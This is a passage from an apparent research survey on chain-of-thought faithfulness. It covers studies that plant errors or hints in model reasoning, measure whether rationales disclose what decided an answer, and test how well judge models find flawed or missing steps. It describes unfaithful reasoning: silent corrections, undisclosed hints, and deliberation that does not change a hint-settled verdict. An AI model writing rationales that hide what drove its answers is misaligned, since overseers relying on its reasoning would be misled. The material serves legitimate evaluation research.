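*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117 of 945. On those problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero. The write-up concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe frontier models. But GPT-4o was also in the original study,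 and it too lost almost nothing on the filtered problems. This suggests that the difference comes more from the filtering than from progress in the models.

However, the filter was strict enough to remove "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful pupil would ignore. A language model used to judge ambiguity may well reject exactly those clauses that mislead language models. The rerun shows that these models can ignore clearly irrelevant facts, but it doesn't show that the 2024 failures all came from reasonable readings of unclear questions.

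All three studies scored only the final answers. A model that gets 7 bags for 9 trays can't have recalled the original answer of 3, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model has some working method, but it doesn't show whether that is the method it wrote down.

### Recovery from a planted error

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. They edited the beginnings in five ways, one of which was to change the result of a calculation. Each model completed 100 problems from both the correct and the edited beginnings.

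| Model | Accuracy, correct beginning | Accuracy, planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The small models often followed the error, while the large ones mostly recovered. Three other edits lowered scores only slightly on average, by about 2 points for removing steps, 3 for adding a false equation attributed to the problem's author, and less than 1 for adding irrelevant remarks. Converting a correct intermediate result into other units lowered scores by 9 points, but many of the questions don't specify a unit, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

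von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the models' own reasoning instead. They used nine open reasoning models and problems that every model had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each rationale at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and applied seven edits:

- two harmless ones, a paraphrase of the text so far and a correct step by another model
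- two kinds of noise, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia
- three misleading ones, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated rationale

The model then wrote eight continuations and passed if at least five reached the right answer. Most models almost always passed, whatever the edit. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by the models' own reasoning.

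These rates are high partly because the test used only problems the models could already solve, and because every edit except the paraphrase left the earlier steps intact. Aravindan and Kejriwal's models had to continue someone else's solution, which they may have been less likely to correct than their own. The contrast between the studies is still suggestive. In a related test by von Recum and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model passed the test on 94% of problems, while the ordinary Llama model of the same size lost 35 points after a single planted error.

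Models often begin to recover from an edit with a word such as "Wait". Normally, about 15% of sentences in the rationales expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed most of the doubt from the existing text. The models then continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Paraphrasing had left accuracy about the same in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 tests, but that model had not been trained in long, self-correcting reasoning.

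To test whether doubt itself helps, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" immediately after the edits to the logic problems. This raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening at the 10% mark. It raised the rate by less than one point when the edit was a wrong step, though there was little room for improvement in that case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expressing doubt helps a model return to its topic, but it provides hardly any evidence that doing so helps a model find an arithmetic error.

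Recovery also takes extra text. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rationales by at least 53% in every model and more than sevenfold in the smallest. A score based on the answer alone doesn't measure this added length.

### Robust or unfaithful

Suppose a grader inserts the error "6 × 12 = 81" into a model's written steps and the model still answers 3. The unchanged answer is a success in a test of recovery, but in a test of dependence it is a sign that the model didn't use the steps. The correct interpretation depends on what the model wrote between the error and the answer.

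If a model corrects an error in an edited step by writing, for example, "Wait, 6 × 12 is 72", it is right to interpret this as robustness, because the rationale includes both the error and the correction and so is a reasonable record of what happened. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, the edited solution gave Carmen $89 instead of $33, and Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and recalculated.

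If the model silently corrected the error and wrote "72 − 45 = 27", it did not use the planted line, and it may not have used the original "6 × 12 = 72" either. In that case the written reasoning is unfaithful, at least for that line. Mistral Large's response to Carmen's problem falls between a silent correction and an explicit one. The model wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then wrote 33 without mentioning the 89.

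A model that follows an error inserted into its written steps passes a test of whether its answer depends on those steps, but fails a test of whether it can recover from the error. In a problem about buttons, GPT-4o-mini accepted "42 + 14 = 54" and answered 27 instead of 28, so the steps clearly influenced its answer. A grader looking for good reasoning should still prefer Gemini's response.

A correction written in the steps could also have no effect on the answer, so a grader might edit that too. If "Wait, 6 × 12 is 72" becomes "Wait, 6 × 12 is 63", a model that relies on the correction will continue with 63 − 45 = 18 and answer 2, unless it corrects the number again. The baker's problem contains everything needed to detect a wrong product, so a capable model should recover from one. Planting an arithmetic error is therefore a good way to test whether a model can recover from mistakes,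 but it gives only weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the written steps.

Both studies judged recovery by the final answer, so their success rates combine corrections the model wrote out with corrections it made silently. Their examples include both kinds but don't show how often each occurs.

### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

When an answer changes between runs, a faithful rationale should usually change too. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found many cases in which the rationale hardly changed. The experiment tested eight models on 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. The eight included versions of the same model with and without separate thinking.

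The main comparison used questions about obscure subjects. In one condition, the model first answered from memory and the user then presented a document as a source. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", converted the remaining text into vectors and compared them. On a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.817 when the answers agreed, 0.784 when they were opposite and 0.140 for texts about different questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer. It cited specific facts when the user presented the document as a source and expressed uncertainty when the prompt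 told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Its two rationales had a similarity of 0.916, and both mentioned his astronomy, a comet he discovered and his guitar teaching. But one said there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, while the other said the document's claim didn't fit what the model knew. The two answers differed because of this one sentence in a paragraph of otherwise shared facts.

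The similarity score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. It mostly measures shared subject matter, and the removed phrases would have shown whether the model was relying on the document or on its memory. The result does show that opposite answers can come with rationales that look alike. The decisive difference may be a single clause, so a grader who checks the facts about comets and guitars will give both texts almost the same mark.

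In the models that reveal their thinking, the thinking was less similar between opposite answers (0.709) than the visible explanation was (0.787). Most of that gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### One rationale, several models

A rationale can also be stable across the models that read it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's rationale to other models in place of their own reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini first removed any statement of the answer so that the other models couldn't copy it. On 100 medical calculations, agreement among five models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%.

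Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. OpenThinker-7B got 24% of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 44% with a rationale from GPT-OSS-20B. But OpenThinker's rationales lowered the accuracy of the stronger QwQ-32B from 38% to 26%. The receiving models evidently used the rationales, even when that lowered their accuracy.

Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's rationale helped weaker models solve competition problems they could not solve alone, even when the two models came from different companies. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on the task and on whether the receiving model may go on reasoning. On AIME problems, models that had to answer immediately gained little until they had seen most of the text. When von Recum and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue QwQ-32B's edited rationales,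 its pass rate was 67.1%, barely above the 65.3% it achieved with its own. It could already solve those problems, so its failures probably did not come from a missing idea.

Transfer shows that a text contains enough to guide a reader to an answer, which is close to coverage, but it provides no evidence about how the first model reached that answer. A rationale written in private shorthand might accurately record the reasoning of the model that wrote it but be useless to every other model.

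### Stable but idle, faithful but variable

Stability isn't sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose a model has memorised the baker's answer and always writes the same three lines before giving it. The lines will be perfectly stable under resampling, even though they don't affect the answer. Rewording the problem may not reveal this either, because the model might work out 7 bags for 9 trays in its forward passes and write 108 and 63 without using them. Editing a step is more revealing, because the model would still answer 7 if the 108 were changed to 117, without correcting the change.

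Written steps can also be faithful without being stable. A model might subtract rolls in one run and bags in the next, and describe each method accurately. Its text changes, but its answer is 3 both times. Another model might wrongly write "72 − 45 = 36" in one run out of five and answer 4. Its text and answer both vary, but each rationale can still show where the answer came from. Forcing the five texts to match would make at least one of them false.

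Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see the erratic influences on its output, while someone using the model to learn about a subject needs an explanation that leaves them out. That explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. *ExSum* likewise treats stability as an aid to understanding.

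Premise 4 needs stability for a different reason. A model that answers "4 bags" in one run out of five uses an unreliable method, even if all five of its rationales are accurate.

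## Agreement between the measures and the test of prediction

Editing the steps tests dependence, planting hints tests disclosure, and resampling or rewording tests stability. Researchers often report all of these results as "faithfulness". If the tests measured a single quality, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the others.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. The tests change something the model reads and compare what it writes before and after, without examining how the network produced either text. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could answer by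 one internal process, explain its answer by another, and still produce texts that agree.

The argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. When the rationale comes before the answer, changing a step such as "6 × 12 = 72" is an experiment on the process, even if the experimenter sees only text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the text. Editing tests give direct evidence that the answer depends on the text, but only indirect evidence that the text describes how the model decided.

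Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each token of the prompt contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. To estimate the contributions, they hide different parts of the prompt and record how the probability of the output changes. They scale the results so that their absolute values add up to 1, and average them over all the tokens of the explanation. Then

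CC-SHAP = cosine similarity between (contributions to the answer) and (contributions to the explanation)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the baker's prompt contains a note giving the answer as 4. The note contributes 0.8 to the answer, and each of the problem's four numbers contributes 0.05. If each number contributes 0.25 to the explanation and the note contributes nothing, the score is 0.12. If the note instead contributes 0.6 to the explanation and each number contributes 0.1, the score is 0.98.

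But the second explanation need not mention the note. It could say "72 − 45 = 36", where the model chose 36 because of the note, and still score 0.98. CC-SHAP can detect that the same inputs shaped both texts, but not whether a reader would learn about those inputs from the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness.

### Different verdicts on the same model

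They also ran the earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the share of rationales that passed for two of the models on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | A rationale passes if | LLaMA 2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The answer stays the same, or the text mentions the hint | 1% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
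| Cutting short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Filler | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Inserted mistake | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly changed its answers in response to any of the edits, so it passed every test in which the answer should stay the same and failed every test in which it should change. LLaMA's results also differ far too much between tests for them all to be measuring the same quality, even allowing for the small samples.

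Newer measures agree with one another only slightly better. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that its own measure correlates at about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with the unlearning test, though only for one small model on one logic dataset. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to do better on one text-editing measure did not always improve its scores on the others.

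### Cases with a known answer

When the measures disagree, they can't all be right about the same thing, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. To find that out, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct such cases by changing what a model treats as true.

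In one example, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. They edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another copy to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer No, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure, applied to the first copy, should give this explanation a higher score than "Rihanna is a lawyer". Zaman and Srivastava call the success rate causal diagnosticity:

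diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

The tests covered seven measures on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. The results for two of the tasks show how much the scores depend on whether the model is Qwen-2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
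|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

No measure beat chance in every comparison. On facts, the filler test usually picked the faithful explanation for Qwen and the unfaithful one for Gemma. In the February 2025 version of the study, paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, significantly above chance in five of eight comparisons, but never by much. *CASE* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that filler and cutting short are among the most reliable, so naming a single best measure would be unwise. On multi-step questions, the task most like a worked solution, no measure was significantly better than chance.

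The labels in the known cases are also uncertain, because an "edit" in the main experiments is a new fact stated in the prompt, which the model may or may not adopt. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on facts, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 was on analogies, where the labels are least trustworthy. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves, and when Qwen wrote its own, most scores for the rationale measures were close to 0.5.

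Measures that give only a yes or no did worst, often scoring close to zero. The near-zero scores mostly reflect ties, which the formula counts as failures, rather than unfaithful explanations being rated above faithful ones. Under this rule, choosing yes or no by coin toss would score 0.25, not 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava graded the filler test by the change in probability instead of pass or fail, its score for Qwen on facts rose from 0.01 to 0.82.

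*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared measures with human labels instead. One measure deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. It ranked a faithful rationale above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A prompted judge model, GPT-4o-mini, did so 77% of the time. People can't see a model's process either, so the judge may have done well by favoring the same texts that people find convincing. Assuming that rationales with wrong answers were unfaithful would have scored 70%.

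The deletion measure also tended to rank rationales wrongly on cases that don't rely on human labels. Angdembay and colleagues collected rationales in which a model had first answered wrongly, then followed a correct hint without mentioning it. They compared these with rationales for problems the model had solved unaided. The measure ranked the unaided rationales as more faithful only 39% of the time for a Llama model and 25% for a Qwen model. The labels are noisy, since Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems on one more try without the hint. Still, they argue convincingly that a model recovers easily from a missing step when it can solve the problem itself, but needs every line when it can't.

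This result counts less against the deletion measure than it seems to, because the labels record an omission, which concerns premise 3, while deletion tests premise 2. A rationale can satisfy one premise without the other, which probably explains much of the disagreement between measures. A grader should therefore report which premise each test addresses instead of combining the results into one faithfulness score.

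### Prediction on changed inputs

The test of prediction relies on several premises. If a rationale states what decided the answer, a reader should be better able to predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose the model answers 4 because a note gives that answer, and the reader must predict its answer when the note gives 5 instead. A rationale that discloses the note helps the reader predict 5, but one that presents the 4 as the result of arithmetic does not. The prediction can also fail if the model's behaviour is unstable.

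Researchers call this quality simulatability. Zaman and Srivastava included a version that scored close to zero, but their observer predicted the answer to the original question. Both explanations about Rihanna lead to No, so ties were almost inevitable. On the changed question "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", the two explanations would lead to different predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use changed questions and subtract what the observer could predict anyway. The observer always sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> are its accuracies in these two conditions, then

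simulatability gain = *A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>

normalised gain = (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 points. Errors fall from 30 to 21, so the normalised gain is 9/30, or 0.30. An improvement from 90 to 93 would also give 0.30, and a fall from 70 to 64 would give −0.20.

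### Eighteen models and five observers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, an employee will leave, or a car should swerve. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. For most datasets, the second question in each pair described another real case that differed from the first in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models acted as observers.

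Explanations helped observers predict every model. Averaged over the observers, the gain was 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gain was 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 28%.

Some failures don't show in the averages. The normalised gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers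 predicted wrongly after reading them. That label is too strong for some cases, since it applies even if all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

No explanation could prevent every prediction error, because the models sometimes change their answers at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew a model's most common answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so random changes in the answers explain only a small part of the shortfall from 100%.

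### What the observer learns from the text

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. An observer who reads that chest pain during exercise is a warning sign may learn some medicine, and may then predict any competent model better. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises a related worry, that people may predict from their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Subtracting *A*<sub>0</sub> corrects for what the observer already knew, but not for what they learned from the explanation.

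Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. A model's own explanations worked better in all five families. The advantage was largest for GPT-5 models, with a normalised gain of 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from other models', and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

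The difference appears to be real, but the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore can't be evidence that a model reported its own process. The remaining advantage of about two to four points is better evidence, although a model could gain it without introspection. In a summary of the study, Mayne and colleagues point out that a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training.

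Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the observers. When a model's answer had not changed, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any text that makes the original answer seem well founded might have this effect. Stronger observers were less biased and gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

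*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as observers can ignore the explanation, in which case a low gain may reflect the observer rather than the text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that making explanations more fluent did not necessarily make them more useful for prediction.

### Which inputs to change

The result also depends on how much the changed questions differ from the original. If they differ too little, the answer rarely changes, so the observer can predict it without the explanation. If they differ too much, the observer needs information that the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. This explanation doesn't help an observer predict how the model will answer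 when asked to compare a pea and a dollar bill. In their own data, the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ.

The gain can disappear with different tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, using observers ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the observers' predictions. The paper suggests that the choice of tasks may explain the contrast with the positive result from Mayne and colleagues. That result is therefore good evidence about short judgements from a table of features, but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

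The test of prediction transfers poorly to GSM8K. If the baker sells 36 rolls instead of 45, an observer who can do arithmetic will predict that the model answers 4 bags without reading its steps, because a capable model will usually be right. The observer's accuracy without the steps, *A*<sub>0</sub>, is then close to 1, which leaves few errors to remove and makes the normalised gain very noisy. The test is more useful where models make judgements that an observer can't calculate.

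Most of the evidence also concerns short explanations rather than the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations written before the answer and explanations written after it. Giving observers the raw chains of thought from Qwen 3 models also improved the observers' predictions, but consistently less than the explanations did. The chains of thought were about five times as long, so the observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

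### Predicting without describing the mechanism

A rationale can let an observer predict a model's answers perfectly without describing how the model produces them. An observer who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account, that it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, would still predict 95 and would be right about most other short sums. The model's actual method might give different answers from the school method on much longer numbers, but the observer would discover this only if tested on such numbers. A high prediction score therefore shows only that a rationale summarises the model's behaviour on the inputs tested.

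For some purposes, that may be enough. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making self-consistency an explicit goal of training, and count a self-description as faithful if it matches the model's behaviour across a set of inputs. Grading one rationale at a time cannot check such a match. The score also becomes harder to interpret once developers train for it, as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) already does. A model can improve the match by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. In the second case, GPT-5.2 would keep its stated principle and stop swerving when the sexes are swapped, but its original explanation of why it had spared the women would be no more accurate.

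## What a reader can judge from the text alone

Editing steps, planting hints, resampling and changing the question all require running the model again, but most graders, whether people or judge models, only read the text. How reliable their grades are depends on whether they are looking for a wrong step, a missing step, the step that decided the answer, or a sign that the text describes the model's process inaccurately.

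### Finding a wrong step

To measure how well judges find errors, researchers need solutions with an error in a known place. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, made such solutions from PRM800K, the collection of human step labels. They took 450 solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which labellers had marked every step positive. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the step before, and the other steps were left unchanged. Often the rewrite changed only a number or a sign, for example turning "add 19x" into "subtract 19x". In the baker's problem, "72 − 45 = 27" might become "72 + 45 = 117", while the next line would still divide 27 by 9.

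Three judge models then did two tasks. In one, they read the solution up to the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the first bad step or reported none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: wrong step caught | One step: sound step flagged | Whole solution: some error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: sound solution flagged |
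|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most wrong steps in the single-step task, but it also rejected nearly a third of the sound ones. When given whole solutions with a planted error, all three judges usually reported an error but identified the right step much less often. They also flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions with no planted error. Some of the apparently correct detections must therefore have been about a different step.

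Long solutions give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of sound steps and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about three quarters of sound 13-step solutions. A few of the alarms may be justified, since PRM800K's labellers made mistakes too, but those mistakes probably don't explain most of the alarms.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose one solution in 20 contains a wrong step. A judge with o4-mini's rates would flag 94% of the flawed solutions and 40% of the sound ones, so about one flag in nine would be correct. On GSM8K, where solutions with right answers contain wrong steps even less often, most flags would be false unless the judge were much more accurate on short solutions.

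When the judges reported an error in a flawed solution, 76% to 81% of their answers were within two steps of the planted error, and they tended to pick a step too early. That is accurate enough to show a person where to look, but not to reward or punish individual steps in training.

The kind of error also made a difference. o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the rewrites that swapped a number or an operator, but 81% of those that reworded the step more heavily, a sample of only 37. The steps it caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. Judges thus seem to do best when much of the checking is calculation. All three studies date from 2025 and used a single prompt for each task, so newer models or better instructions may well do better.

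### Noticing a missing step

Mittal and Arike also deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps from the same solutions and had the judges score coverage from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average scores were 2.9 for o4-mini, 3.0 for GPT-4.1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with a reference score of 2.2. They conclude that judges systematically overrate incomplete reasoning.

GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced the reference scores after seeing the original solution and a list of the removed steps. It doesn't seem to have gained much from being compared with itself, because o4-mini's average was slightly closer to the reference at every level of deletion. But the reference scores still come from a single model, and the list of removed steps may have led it to score lower. Nobody checked the reference scores against human scores.

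A score near 3 is also more reasonable than it seems. The rubric gives a 3 to a text with most of the steps, and only steps in the middle of each solution could be deleted. In a 13-step solution, the middle is eight steps, so deleting 70% of them removes six and leaves seven of the 13. Later steps also repeat many earlier results, so a missing line is easy to overlook.

The rankings are better evidence that the judges read poorly. Among solutions that had lost 70% of their middle steps, some had lost more important steps than others, and a good judge should detect which. But the correlation between the scores each judge gave with and without being told what was missing was only 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At 10% deletion, DeepSeek's correlation was about zero because it gave almost every solution a 4. One likely reason for the poor rankings is that a model that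 can solve the problem fills in small gaps without detecting them.

### Which step decided the answer

A reader might also try to judge which steps mattered. That is closer to premise 2, and many graders do it implicitly when they credit a model for a clever check or a change of approach. To find out whether such judgements are right, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, needed a measure of importance that doesn't depend on reading. They took one from reinforcement learning, where the advantage of an action is how much it improves on what would have been expected without it:

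advantage = *Q* − *V*

Here *V* is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer, right or wrong, when it continues from just before the step, and *Q* is the same chance just after it. Du and colleagues estimated each by letting the model continue 50 times. If the original answer is 3, and 30 of 50 continuations from just before the line "72 − 45 = 27" reach it, compared with 45 of 50 from just after, the line's advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Bachmann and colleagues measured *V* as the stability of a partial rationale, so advantage is the change in stability from one step to the next.

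In the worst case, comparing two samples of 50 would often miss a change smaller than about 0.28. Du and colleagues therefore looked for places where the chance jumped from one steady level to another, and pooled all the samples on each side of the jump. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that the jump was larger than 0.1. When they applied the procedure to half of the samples, 97% to 99% of the steps it selected passed again on the other half.

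One rationale for a competition geometry problem shows how hard such steps can be to spot. The model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first self-check didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say the two look equally important on the page, since the second names a particular point and the first could appear in any solution. But few readers would guess that their effects differed so much.

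The main tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking mode turned off. Each model answered 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets ten times. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's responses. Almost every response on the AIME sets contained at least one, but a smaller share of responses did on GSM8K and MATH500. In responses that reached the correct answer, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely steps to be consequential. The statement of the final answer was the most likely in responses that ended wrongly, which suggests that the model often gave a wrong answer that its earlier steps had not led to.

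### Required steps with no advantage

A step can be necessary for the answer and still have an advantage of almost zero. Suppose a model writes "6 × 12 = 72" in 98% of its runs and then always reaches 3. In the other 2% it writes something else and reaches 3 only one time in ten. Then

*V* = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.982

*Q* = 1

advantage = 1 − 0.982 = 0.018

The step is far from consequential by the 0.1 standard. But compared with runs that lack it, the difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Du and colleagues prove that the two figures are always related in the same way:

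difference from runs without the step = advantage ÷ (1 − probability of writing the step)

In the example, this is 0.018 ÷ 0.02 = 0.9. A more predictable step has a smaller advantage, however much the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues describe a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its working. Each intermediate result is needed, but none changes what the model was going to answer. They didn't measure the difference from runs without the step, because someone would have to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

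Advantage therefore measures how much a step changed the likely outcome, not whether the answer depends on that step in the sense of premise 2. Planting an 81 in a rationale with no consequential steps could still show that the answer fully depends on what is written. Du and colleagues are clear about this distinction, but some of their conclusions seem to overlook it. They take the low share of consequential responses on GSM8K as a sign that written reasoning is largely superfluous there. But a model that reliably writes 72, then 27, then 3 would produce a low share too, even if it needs each line.

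They also report that in 25% of the smallest model's responses, the chance of a right answer was clearly above one half from the first step onwards, compared with 39% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With thinking turned on, the smallest model's share rose from 24% to 61% on a smaller group of datasets. They conclude that larger models and thinking help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, so a high chance at the start means that it will probably reach the right answer by writing, which doesn't show that it already has the answer. Asking for the answer without any reasoning would test that.

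Advantage is more revealing when only the prompt changes. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 anecdotes in which readers had clearly judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the storyteller was not in the wrong, that fell to 15%, and the model reached the expert's verdict 95% of the time, up from 37% without the hint. The hinted responses were nearly as long, averaging about 16 steps instead of 19, and in the printed example the model weighs both sides at length before it agrees with the expert. A reader would see deliberation in both cases, but with the hint the outcome was usually close to settled before it started.

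### Predicting importance from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether judges could tell from reading which steps were consequential, as measured by advantage. The judges were four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each received the problem, the right answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the steps a judge ranks highest are consequential. Guessing scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels are estimated from samples and are therefore noisy. To estimate the highest realistic score, they used half of the samples to predict the labels computed from the other half. These predictions scored about 0.6.

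The best untrained judge scored 0.065 on the main datasets and 0.080 on another competition set, about three or four times better than guessing but only a ninth to a sixth of the ceiling. When judges were asked directly for a step's advantage, larger ones did better. Judges of every size did no better than guessing when they instead estimated the model's chance of reaching its answer at each point and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the next.

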